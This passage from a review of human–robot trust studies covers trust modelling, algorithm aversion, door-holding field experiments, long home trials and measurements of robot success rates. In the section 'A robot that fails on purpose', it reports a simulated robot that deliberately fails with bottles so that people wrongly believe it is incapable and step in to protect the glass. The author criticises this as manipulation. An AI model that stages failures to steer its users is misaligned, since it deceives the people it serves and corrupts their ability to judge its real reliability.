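The robot uses the same steps in reverse to estimate a person's trust from what they do. If the person lets it take the can, it raises its estimate, and if they grab the can, it lowers it. The robot then follows the plan with the highest expected total score, allowing for how each move affects the person's later decisions. A planning problem with a hidden quantity, such as trust, is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The best plan was to take the bottles, then the can and then the glass. People rarely stop the robot from taking a bottle,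 because dropping one carries no penalty, and every bottle it carries raises their trust before it reaches for something breakable.

Online, people stopped this robot 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass than they stopped the one that started with the glass. In the laboratory, they stopped it 100% less often at the can and 71% less often at the glass. Teams scored significantly more points with this robot in both versions. But each laboratory group had only ten people, so a fall of 71% must mean that seven people stopped the other robot at the glass and two stopped this one. Chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

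Average trust ratings barely differed between the two orders. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes carrying extra weight. When the robot began with the glass and people let it, their trust jumped, which offset the effect of more frequent interventions. Whatever the reason, the questionnaire did not detect a change that halved interventions at the can.

The evidence that trust drives these decisions is weak. A version of the model that left out trust and gave each object a fixed belief fitted the data almost as well (a log-likelihood of −156.40, against −153.37 with trust, where higher is better). The version with trust has two adjustable numbers per object instead of one, and a standard penalty for the three extra numbers would remove nearly all of its advantage. How much people stood to lose explains their choices better than how much they said they trusted the robot.

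### Were people wrong to stop it?

Chen and colleagues describe the participants' trust as poorly calibrated because the robot could handle everything on the table. But the participants didn't know how often the robot succeeded. They knew only the payoffs, which put the break-even success rate for the wine glass at 75%.

Probability theory suggests how a sensible person would act on so little evidence. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely at the start, the robot's expected success rate after *n* successes in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Before the first object this is 50%, so the person should protect the glass if it comes first. After three bottles and a can it is 83%, so they should let the robot take the glass. Participants' behaviour shifted in the same direction. They undertrusted the robot, relying on it less than its ability warranted, but those who met the glass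 first had no good reason to rely on it more.

The same calculation shows a weakness in starting with easy objects, because it treats success with a bottle as evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. Starting with easy objects improved calibration here because the robot happened to be good with glasses too. After the first few moves, people would put just as much trust in a robot that carries bottles well but breaks nearly every glass. Robot foundation models perform very unevenly on tasks that look alike, so this approach would increase reliance on good and bad robots equally.

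This experiment couldn't show that people are unreasonably cautious, because there was only one wine glass on the table. Researchers would need to find people still protecting wine glasses after watching the robot carry 20 of them safely. The bottles offer a partial test, because participants gained nothing by stopping the robot from taking them, and they mostly let it do so even when their trust was low. Real breakages might make people more cautious. Participants received $1 online or $10 in the laboratory for completing the study, so they lost only points if a glass broke.

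### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues also used the model to work out what a robot should do when people trust it too much. In a simulation, they gave the robot a 90% chance of failing with the wine glass, so the person needed to step in. The robot's best plan was to start with the glass, because people were most likely to stop it at the beginning, and their caution, which had wasted effort in the experiment, would prevent breakages.

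The researchers then allowed the simulated robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan now started with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot take the can, the robot estimated that their trust was high and failed with the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, by which time the person would probably intervene. If the person took the can themselves, the robot did not try to lower their trust further.

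Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that kept trust as high as possible. The difference is statistically significant, as even a small one would be with so many runs, but it is only about a tenth of the reward for one wine glass. Still, it shows that maximising trust can be the wrong goal. The simulation had no human participants, so it is unknown whether real people would respond to staged failures in this way.

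The plan also manipulates users by making them falsely believe that the robot can't hold a bottle, so that they will protect the glass. In its defence, they would want the glass protected, and the arm that Chen and colleagues used could not speak. But a robot that can calculate that it will probably break the glass could show a red light or leave the glass on the table. Staged failures also make people's trust less accurate for everything except the glass. In a household, the owner would start carrying the bottles herself, and if she found out that some failures were deliberate, she could no longer learn much from the real ones.

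### When failures happen early

Genuine failures can also leave people trusting a robot less than it later deserves. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, using a real robot on a slalom course. The robot could drive itself, or the participant could switch to a shared mode and steer with some help. Participants had to finish quickly while doing a second task. On set stretches of the course, the robot's self-driving became unreliable and it sometimes turned the wrong way.

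These drops in reliability affected people's trust and changed how often and when they switched modes. But people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This could make calibration harder, because someone who drives badly in shared mode may trust the robot less as a result.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to see what prompted the switches. The robot's interface gave a spoken warning after every wrong turn, but only 39 of 400 switches followed a warning. Among people who reacted to warnings, those who had ignored more of them trusted the robot less but spent more time in self-driving mode. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't separate its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier mode. The researchers had deliberately made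 the workload heavy, so falling trust did not necessarily lead people to take over.

The timing of a failure seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. Yanco explains in *Designing Robots for Humans* that surveys at the end of a run can hide the effect, so the team also measured trust during the drive. In that experiment, with 12 people, early drops in reliability affected trust differently from later ones. Chen and colleagues summarise the team's work as showing dramatically lower trust after early failures, but Kaniarasu and colleagues conclude that people were slower to recognise a drop near the start. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examined repeated failures by a robot collaborator and found that a failure's place in the sequence had no detectable effect on trust once the analysis allowed for how much people had trusted the robot just before it. A bad first day may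 well put an owner off a robot, but these experiments don't establish that the effect lasts.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Psychologists have better evidence that people abandon a machine that outperforms them, but it comes from experiments on statistical forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people predicted either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In the first experiment, some participants saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

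The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting about students and 90–97% larger when forecasting about airline passengers. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw before choosing, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

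Confidence ratings help explain this. Seeing the model's forecasts reduced participants' confidence in the model in all four experiments, from 3.04 to 2.49 out of 5 in the first. Seeing a person's forecasts reduced confidence in that person in only one experiment, even though the person made larger errors. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so it wasn't just vanity.

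The most important difference between these experiments and the home is how well the person can do the task. Dietvorst's participants were poor forecasters, so rejecting the model cost them money. An owner can carry a wine glass across a kitchen almost without fail, so if she takes over after seeing the robot drop one, she is probably right. Algorithm aversion is a greater danger in jobs that people also do badly, such as remembering whether they have taken a pill. The experiments also forced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas an owner can take back the glasses and leave the towels to the robot, which may reduce the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

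### Ignoring a rude robot's warnings

A person can also undertrust a robot by ignoring it when it is right. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes an experiment with 30 people in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. While they worked on Sudoku puzzles, a robot interrupted them four times to say that the oven was on, that the kitchen power sockets were on, that some sockets were still on, and that another robot was overheating in a different room. The warnings about the oven and sockets were true. The researchers had made it hard to check whether the other robot was overheating.

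The robot behaved politely with half of the participants. With the rest, it passed too close, approached from behind, faced the floor when it spoke and was abrupt. Those were the only differences, so participants could learn nothing about the oven from the robot's manners.

| Warning | Responded to the polite robot | Responded to the rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| The oven is on | 79% | 50% |
| Some sockets are still on | 71% | 31% |
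| A robot is overheating | 79% | 56% |

People who met the rude robot also rated the hazards as less dangerous. When they did respond, they took longer to fix the problem, and some did nothing but look around. Menon did not expect statistically significant differences in the questionnaires from such a small study, and the response rates are nearly as uncertain. The percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 people, so the widest gap would be between 10 of 14 people responding and 5 of 16. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15 in a single comparison, and more often when there are several, as there were here.

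If the effect is real, it parallels that of the robotic dog, whose attentiveness may have led students to copy its wrong answers. In both cases, people seem to have judged a robot's competence by its manners. But part of the rude robot's effect was useful, because its users examined the kitchen more thoroughly before acting, which is the right response to a warning from a source of unknown reliability. The people at risk were those who stayed at the table while the oven was on.

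### Newer experiments with robots

A search turned up few experiments from 2025 and 2026 on undertrust of physical robots, and the closest ones measure something slightly different. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people online to bet $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. Participants then watched a video of the attempt. They bet again before each of two more videos, both of which showed the robot succeeding.

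The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence to make a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to +5 (sure of the robot). The score fell by 3.40 when the first video showed the robot pushing the bottle across the table without gripping it, and by 2.46 when it showed the robot freezing for 15 seconds. But when the robot smoothly dropped a reusable thermos in the bin instead of the bottle, the score rose by 0.19, and 42% of those viewers thought it had done the job. The evidence that the type of failure mattered is weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), but the pattern is worrying for homes because throwing away the owner's thermos does more harm than leaving a bottle on the table.

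After two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. They were much more forgiving than Dietvorst's forecasters, and their bets were about what the simple rule above would recommend. Under that rule, a robot that has failed on its only attempt has an expected success rate of 33%, which makes the coin the better bet, but two successes after that raise the rate to 60% and favor the robot. People who had seen only a failure in the first video were still slightly less confident than the others at the end, which is also reasonable. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, had earlier seen a similar dip and recovery among 12 people whom a small robot guided through mazes taped on the floor. One of the 12 did make a mistake by trusting the robot too little. The robot had led this person along a needlessly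 long route, and when the same maze came up again, the person repeated that route from memory, although the robot would have recommended a shorter one.

The most direct measurement of needless intervention comes from robot training. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when it stalled. The researchers estimated the value of each human correction and of the action the robot was about to take. By their estimates, 30–48% of corrections were no better than the robot's action. One unhelpful correction doesn't prove that the whole takeover was a mistake, and a robot in training is hardly competent. But these were experienced operators, and a family would probably do worse.

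### Do people obey requests and protect fragile things?

The experiments on both errors only loosely fit a pattern in which people comply when a robot asks them to do something and intervene when it handles something fragile.

| Experiment | What the robot did | What it cost people not to rely on it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged fire | Pointed to an exit | Finding another way out through smoke | All of the first 26 followed |
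| Odd requests at a friend's house | Asked for favours | Awkwardness | Most complied |
| Mazes on the floor (Mason and colleagues) | Recommended turns | Working out the route | Followed 93% of directions |
| Hazard warnings (Menon) | Reported dangers | Nothing immediate | 71–79% responded if it was polite, 31–56% if it was rude |
| Cat feeding (*The Development of Overtrust*) | Fed a cat | A day's safari | Checked less and less |
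| Table clearing, glass first (Chen and colleagues) | Reached for the glass | The chance of 3 points | Seven of ten in the laboratory stopped it |
| Table clearing, glass last (Chen and colleagues) | Reached for the glass | The chance of 3 points | Two of ten in the laboratory stopped it |

People don't reliably do what a robot asks. The rude robot also told people about hazards, but many stayed in their seats. In the online mazes, many people stopped following the robot after a single failure. The 93% figure from the floor mazes also overstates compliance, because whenever someone left the recommended path, the robot gave new directions from wherever they were.

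Fragility is no better as a predictor. People in the laboratory protected the wine glass mainly when the robot reached for it first, though it was just as breakable when the robot reached for it last. The cat-feeding experiment is a stronger counterexample. Its 110 participants imagined leaving a beloved cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari trip. Each day they could go on safari, where they had no phone, or make a dull drive to another village to check that the robot had fed the cat. As the robot kept succeeding, they checked less often. In the fourth week it failed three days running, and the cat died if its owner had gone on safari on those days. A cat matters more than a glass, but the robot's weeks of success and the appeal of the safari outweighed people's concern for the cat.

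The robot's record and the burden of checking or taking over explain more of these results. People stepped in most when they gave up only the chance to earn a few points and hadn't seen the robot work. They stepped in less after a run of successes, and in the slalom a heavy workload kept some people in self-driving mode even when they trusted the robot less. The burden doesn't explain everything, because most people left their puzzles when the polite robot warned them, although staying would have been easier.

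None of these experiments kept the robot and its record the same while varying only whether it asked first or simply acted and whether the object could break. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) provides part of a suitable design. Before each delivery of medicines, people choose whether to drive the robot themselves or let it work on its own, which succeeds 75% of the time. Because that success rate is fixed, researchers could classify every takeover as sensible or needless if they added payoffs for each item. They would also need to run the experiment for longer than an hour, because a cautious owner might come to trust the robot within a week or might put it away before seeing enough of its work to judge it.

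## Field experiments, long home trials and surveys

Researchers have taken robots into ordinary buildings to see what people do when they don't expect an experiment. They have also left robots in people's homes for months to see what happens once the novelty has gone.

### A robot at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether students would let an unknown robot through a door that opens only with a card. On several evenings in March 2016, a small wheeled robot waited at the entrances of two student residences at Harvard and asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" A hidden researcher drove the robot and chose what it said. The door closed too quickly for the robot to follow someone in, so a student had to hold the door or press the wheelchair button. Signs at every entrance discouraged residents from letting others follow them in, and less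 than a week before the experiment all students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

In some trials the robot stood inside and asked people to let it out. In others it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials, with each group of friends counted as one trial.

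| What the robot did | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Asked to enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The effect of the cookies is the firmest result. Each percentage is very uncertain because so few people took part. 3 helpers out of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 46%, and 16 out of 21 with anything from 53% to 92%. But those ranges don't overlap, so the disguise almost certainly made a difference. Many students who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody who met the cookie robot gave that as a reason for their decision. This supports the suggestion from the laboratory that people obey a robot partly because it seems to have a legitimate job, an impression created here by a box, a logo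 and a website.

The comparison between entering and leaving is much less informative. Booth and colleagues expected people to be more willing to let the robot out, because a robot that is leaving poses less of a security risk. People helped it leave in 4 of 10 trials and enter in 3 of 16. The difference was not statistically significant, and they conclude that people were as likely to help it in either direction. But these results are compatible with no difference and with a very large one, so the experiment can't show whether students were thinking about security.

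Groups may have been more helpful partly because only one member needs to hold the door. If each person independently helped 19% of the time, a pair would let the robot in 34% of the time and a group of three 46% of the time. Groups actually let it in 71% of the time, so friends may also have encouraged or reassured each other, as Booth and colleagues suggest. However, if the true rate for individuals were 30%, which the data allow, the number of people in each group would almost account for the difference.

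All this may not be overtrust of robots in particular. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust because the robot could not prove that it had permission. People hold doors for other people too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, and lone students were far stricter with the plain robot than airport staff were with the agents. The experiment had no human courier with the same cookies, so we don't know whether students let the robot in because it was a robot or because they hold doors for anyone with a delivery.

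Students took a real risk by helping, because the robot was sending live video and sound to its operator. The gain from helping to deliver a stranger's cookies is small and the loss from admitting a thief is large, so by the break-even formula, students should have let the robot in only if they were nearly certain it was harmless. Some didn't try to judge this. One group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, and let it in after it ignored the question and repeated its request. Another student relied on the robot with hardly any trust in it, admitting to having helped only to share the video on Snapchat.

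### People who mentioned a bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials, people said the robot might be a bomb, either while talking to it or in the interview afterwards. People still helped the robot in 13 of those 15 trials (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), compared with 51% of the other 57. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, and the students did not seem to be joking.

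Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed that somebody else, such as a security guard, would deal with the danger. That is plausible, but the way the researchers collected the answers could also have produced the pattern. They report asking people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, and people who had refused why they had refused. The first question is a more direct prompt to mention a bomb. The 57 comparison trials also include people who declined to be interviewed and so had less opportunity to mention one. The difference was also not significant (p = 0.078).

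The results therefore don't show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. It is still worrying that in 13 trials, people who had held the door could name a catastrophic risk. Some may have thought of it only when an interviewer asked. If so, a household robot could help by prompting its owner to consider what might go wrong before she lets it start.

### A delivery robot in a library

In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022), Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues found that students at the University of Nevada, Reno were more cautious. The researchers asked students in the library to test a delivery robot's navigation by following it to three stops and dropping off a package at each. The students knew they were in a study, but not that it was about trust. As at Harvard, a person controlled the robot remotely.

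The second stop was outside an unmarked common room that students described as private. When the packages had no labels, nine of 11 individuals left one on the floor outside, while both pairs of friends went in. When the packages were labeled with the name of someone whose office was inside, five of seven individuals went in. Like the cookies, the label seems to have given people a reason to think the errand was legitimate, which it was.

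One route ended at an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute. Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot. But the robot had only beeped, and in a separate test, students didn't understand that they were supposed to open a door for it until it asked in words. The people who left the exit shut had therefore never been clearly asked to open it. A fair comparison with the Harvard robot would require the library robot to ask aloud.

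The researchers also had the robot nudge the emergency exit door. All three students who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it. Unlike the people who followed a robot through smoke, these students saw a failure that was easy to recognise and had an experimenter to tell.

A second route ended beside another emergency exit, and the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had seen it. Six of the 14 individuals or pairs whose robot only beeped had noticed the door, compared with none of the six whose robot gave spoken instructions. If speech made no difference, all six who noticed would still be in the beeping group about one time in 13, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the suspicion that people in the staged fire missed the marked exit because they were watching the robot. A talking robot in a kitchen might similarly distract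 its owner from a pan on the stove.

### Errors on the first day and the last

The people in these buildings spent only a short time with the robot. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues looked at how trust depends on the timing and seriousness of a robot's errors. They began with an online storyboard in which 154 people imagined living with a robot called Jace while it carried out ten tasks. In one version Jace made no errors. In four others it made errors in the first three and last three tasks, with each set either serious or trivial. Serious errors included charging a phone in the toaster and bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol. Trivial ones included picking the wrong puzzle piece.

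A fire then broke out in the kitchen. People could leave it to Jace, deal with it themselves, tackle it together with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade. Their choices differed significantly between versions (p = 0.001). Those who had seen a perfect robot were more likely than expected to leave the fire to it, and those who had seen serious errors at both ends were more likely to deal with it alone.

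Rossi and colleagues also conclude that serious errors do more damage when they come early. The storyboard results give little support for this. One group saw serious errors first and trivial ones last, and another saw them in the opposite order, but neither group's choices differed significantly from the overall pattern.

The storyboard doesn't measure calibration either, because nobody had seen Jace fight a fire. People who left the fire to Jace after it had played music and fed the dog perfectly were extending their trust from easy chores to an unrelated emergency. Besides, the safest response is probably to leave and call the fire brigade, whatever the robot's record.

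The follow-up used a real robot, a Care-O-bot 4, in the Hertfordshire Robot House. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* describes how six people visited twice a week for three weeks. The robot made serious errors on the first day with three of them and on the last day with the other three. It revealed something private to a visitor, and an experimenter rushed into the kitchen and announced that the robot had left the gas on. The other days went smoothly. At the end, an alarm sounded and the robot told the participants there was a fire in the garage.

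Two of the three people who had seen the errors on the last day chose to leave the fire to the robot, and the third wanted to fight it together with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day wanted the robot's help, and two of them preferred to call the fire brigade. With six people, chance would produce a split this complete one time in ten. Nobody had to act on their choice, so the choices show stated intentions, not reliance.

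If the pattern is real, people's trust was poorly calibrated. The participants most willing to let the robot handle a fire had learned that same day that it had apparently left the gas on. Everyone had seen the same errors and successes, but in a different order. That order shouldn't matter if the robot never changes, and if updates change its software, recent errors should count for more because they are evidence about the current version.

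### Goodwill and calibration over time

One possible explanation is that two and a half weeks of good service had built up goodwill. Goodwill is central to *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that people and robots accumulate "relationship equity", an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill each side will show the other. Experience increases or reduces this equity, so the same failure can have a different effect in the first week and the twentieth. A robot can also try to correct a mismatch between trust and ability by dampening people's expectations when they trust it too much and trying to repair their trust when they trust it too little.

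The theory is useful because it treats calibration as something that people and robots have to maintain, whereas most experiments measure trust once or twice. Its weakness for household robots is that an owner's goodwill is separate from the robot's ability. An owner with plenty of goodwill may sensibly forgive an isolated mistake, but she may also dismiss the first signs that an update has made the robot worse. Rossi and colleagues also object that the theory assumes the person wants the relationship to succeed, when someone whose trust has collapsed may no longer care. Their own experiment, with six people and one robot, is far too small to test either point.

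### Why people stop using robots at home

For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) ran the largest of the long home trials. They placed 70 robots in homes for six months and collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning them. They conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and useful for them to keep it, all of which are distinct from trust.

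*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), by the same researchers, describes the robot, a Karotz. It was a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit that read the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and said random phrases. The researchers interviewed people in 21 households before and after it arrived. They did 18 interviews after two weeks, 13 after two months and only seven after six months. One student who was still taking part at the end, and had already tried most of its programs, said it was "more like a toy and at a certain point it becomes boring".

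The shrinking sample makes changes in opinion over time hard to interpret. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), from the same project, reports that people's evaluations of the rabbit fell at first and later rose. The researchers relate the rise to people's known tendency to like things more as they become familiar. But they also noticed in the interviews that the remaining participants were more positive once those who rejected the robot had left, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed. A company that surveys only its active customers would have the same problem.

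To separate undertrust from other reasons for giving up on a robot, it helps to go back to the break-even formula. Someone who undertrusts a robot underestimates *p*, its chance of success. Someone who finds it useless may know exactly how well it works but gets little from a success, so *G* is small. Boredom also lowers *G*, since being amused was much of what the rabbit had to offer. Privacy works differently, because a person who dislikes having a camera in the bedroom pays that cost even when the robot succeeds. If the cost is *c* each time, the break-even success rate becomes

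(*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose an owner values a well-folded pile of towels at 3 points and a badly folded one at −1. If the robot's camera doesn't bother her, the robot has to succeed at least 25% of the time to be worth using. If the loss of privacy takes away 1 point per pile, the robot has to succeed at least 50% of the time, and if it takes away more than 3, even a perfect robot isn't worth using. She can therefore switch the robot off without being wrong about how well it folds.

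A single trust score would mix these reasons together. One person in the Robot House complained that the robot had promised not to tell their secret. That person had learned something accurate about how the robot handled private information, but nothing about whether it could serve a drink.

Experience can also lower people's opinion of robots for good reasons. *Say what you want, I'm not listening!* describes a robot that spent 48 hours unattended in each of 14 homes, asking people questions to help them reflect on their lives. It did not process their answers. Interviews afterwards were generally positive, but questionnaires showed lower trust in robots' advice, more discomfort and less intention to use a robot for long periods. Trusting this particular robot's advice less would be good calibration. But the questions were about robots in general, and people can't learn much about robots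 that understand speech from two days with one that doesn't.

Returning a robot is a clearer signal than a low rating. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* describes a four-month trial of the Hyodol robot and compares people who kept it with those who returned it. In an earlier pilot, which had no comparison group, users took their medicines more regularly and had fewer symptoms of depression. Someone might therefore return a robot that was doing them good. To call this undertrust, researchers would have to show that the person had misjudged what the robot could do and hadn't simply disliked living with it.

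### When people stop noticing the robot

The rabbit trial is also a warning about overtrust. After two months, a mother of young children said that the talking rabbit had attracted a lot of attention at first but that "you are not fully conscious of him anymore". The researchers count this as successful integration into the household, and for a rabbit that reads the weather, it is. But if people got used to a robot with arms in the same way, nobody would be watching when it failed.

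People also lose track of their own habits, which limits what researchers can learn from interviews. *Robots in the Wild*, a six-month study of robot vacuum cleaners in 30 households with 149 home visits, had this problem as use became routine. An owner who no longer thinks about the robot can't accurately report how often she checks on it, so researchers would need records from the robot or the home.

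Owners of robot vacuum cleaners also pick up clutter and move things so the robot can get around. This is a sensible response to knowing the robot's limits, and it raises the success rate, but it also makes the robot's performance depend partly on the owner. If she goes away and a house-sitter leaves clothes on the floor, the robot may start failing at a job she believes it can do reliably.

### What people say and what they do

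In Rossi and colleagues' storyboard experiment, 69% of the 154 participants said they would be comfortable with a robot companion at home, 16% did not want one and the rest were neutral. The participants were online workers, mostly in the United States and India, and three-quarters had no experience with robots. They also answered in 2018 or earlier, before robot foundation models existed, so their answers are a poor guide to demand for today's robots.

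Even a current survey would reveal little about reliance. In the Robot House, four of the six people said they would like the Care-O-bot as a companion, although all six had seen it reveal a secret and apparently leave the gas on. All six would have trusted it to remind them to take medicines, but not to look after their loved ones. A single question about willingness can't distinguish wanting a robot from relying on it, or show which jobs a person would trust it to do.

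After the encounter in the Harvard experiment, the researchers asked people to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. Those who reported more trust were more likely to have helped, but the correlation was 0.38, so stated trust accounted for only about 15% of the variation in who helped.

Lone students who met the plain robot rated their trust at 3.10 on average, and those who met the cookie robot rated it at 3.06, but the second group helped four times as often. Individuals who met the robot on its way out gave the lowest average rating, 1.80, and 40% of them had helped, though many in that condition declined the interview. Men reported considerably more trust than women (3.52 against 2.74), but the researchers found no difference in how often they helped.

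Part of the gap between the trust people report and how they act comes from the question they are asked. In the virtual mazes, where people reported their trust in the particular robot they had just used, their reports matched their choices much more closely. A student deciding whether to hold a door is judging one robot with one errand, and her opinion of autonomous systems in general has little effect on that decision. Similarly, people who tell a survey that they are wary of "robots in the home" may still obey the one in their kitchen when there is a plausible reason for its request.

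In the Robot House, the people who trusted the robot with the fire rated its reliability lower on average (4.17 out of 7) than those who preferred the fire brigade (6.17). There were only a few people in each group, and the answers need not conflict, since someone can think a robot reliable with shopping lists and still want firefighters for a fire. But anyone who used the reliability scores to predict who would rely on the robot would have got it backwards. Two of the six also told the robot, when it asked, that it had made no errors. Rossi and colleagues suspect that they didn't like to criticise it directly, which is a good reason not to have a robot collect feedback on its own performance.

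### What a home trial would need to measure

Field experiments show what people do when they don't expect a test, but each person makes only one or two decisions. Long home trials show how habits form and why people stop using the robots, but they have mostly studied vacuum cleaners and talking companions, whose failures do little harm. Surveys can reach far more people and are the only practical way to learn about those who would never let a robot into their home. These methods measure calibration only if researchers also know how often the robot succeeds at each task and how often its owner expects it to.

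No published trial appears to have measured, in homes, how well people's trust in a robot run by a foundation model matches its reliability. Figure tested robots in 30 unfamiliar homes and counted how often they completed whole chores. Measuring trust calibration would also require data on what residents predicted the robots would do and when they would have stepped in.

A suitable trial would not need to be very large. If a robot did each of five chores once a day for eight weeks, and the owner estimated its chance of success before each attempt, researchers would have 56 attempts per chore. For a chore with a 70% success rate, they could estimate that rate to within about 12 percentage points. This would easily identify an owner who trusts the robot with the stove because it is good with the tap, but it would not distinguish an 80% success rate from a 75% one. An update halfway through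 would leave only 28 attempts per chore for each version.

To learn how interrupted attempts would have ended, researchers could replace the wine glasses with plastic ones on randomly chosen days and ask the owner to let the robot finish but say when she would have stepped in. They could then count how many of those interventions would have prevented a failure and how many would have been unnecessary.

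## Tests of how well robots predict their own failures

Owners can match their trust to a robot's ability only if someone has measured that ability. The best recent measurements come from Figure, which tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported an average success rate of 56%. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) breaks that average down by chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Attempts completed |
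|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) |

Figure also set time limits, such as one minute per toy, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The failure count therefore includes both harmless shortfalls, such as one toy left behind the sofa, and any dangerous moments.

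The robot scores badly on the toys partly because there are so many of them. If success with each item were independent of success with the others, clearing 14 toys 40% of the time would require a 94% success rate per toy, while folding four towels 62% of the time would require 89% per towel. The robot may well be better with a toy than with a towel, and an owner who doesn't mind picking up the last toy can find the robot more useful than the 40% suggests.

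The robot had not encountered the homes or objects before, but Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore on recordings from other places. The test was still harder than those faced by earlier versions of Helix. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) explains that Figure trained those versions on data from the places where they would work. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said that the company had rented the 30 homes. They may have been less cluttered than homes with families in them. The 140 attempts at a chore average fewer than five per home, too few to show whether the robot does well in some homes and badly in others.

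All these numbers will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five sets of robot tests that the best available model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November.

### What a single success rate hides

A robot's chance of success on a particular attempt can differ from its overall success rate. *VLA-REPLICA (2026)* reports tests on a real robot with five versions of each task and three attempts at each version. The robot folded a towel in 11 of 15 attempts (73%), but it succeeded every time in three of the versions and never in another. It pressed a button the requested number of times in only three of 15 attempts, all in the same version.

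That pattern suggests that failures may be predictable, because a robot or its owner could learn to expect a failure that recurs in the same set-up. If the robot failed at random, nobody could make a better prediction than its average failure rate.

Training matters as much as the set-up. *Embodied Interpretability (2026)* found that, in simulation, the model π0.5 took meat off a grill in every attempt but never managed to place cups on a holder, although it had trained on both tasks. On tasks it had not trained on, it succeeded 24% of the time on average, and its failures included closing a laptop lid. But in *Look Before Acting (2026)*, π0.5 closed a laptop lid in 95% of attempts after training on a different set of tasks. Two robots running a model with the same name can therefore perform very differently on the same job.

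Testers also define "success rate" differently. *Beyond Data Scaling (2026)* reports 86.6% for a model clearing a table, but it scores long tasks by the share of steps completed. A robot that completes nine of ten steps and then breaks a plate would score 90% under that rule and zero under Figure's.

The owner's choice of words can matter more than any of this. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup...*, a Physical Intelligence researcher described an early experiment in which a robot succeeded at using an air fryer 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the robot, it succeeded 95% of the time. An owner who phrased the request badly would conclude that the robot couldn't use an air fryer, which would be true only for requests worded like hers.

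### Confidence calibration and its error

A robot's success depends so much on the particular attempt that its own estimate just before it starts could be more useful than a published average. Confidence calibration is how closely the success a robot predicts for itself matches the success it achieves. Zollo and Zemel's *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a robot model as perfectly calibrated if it completes 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

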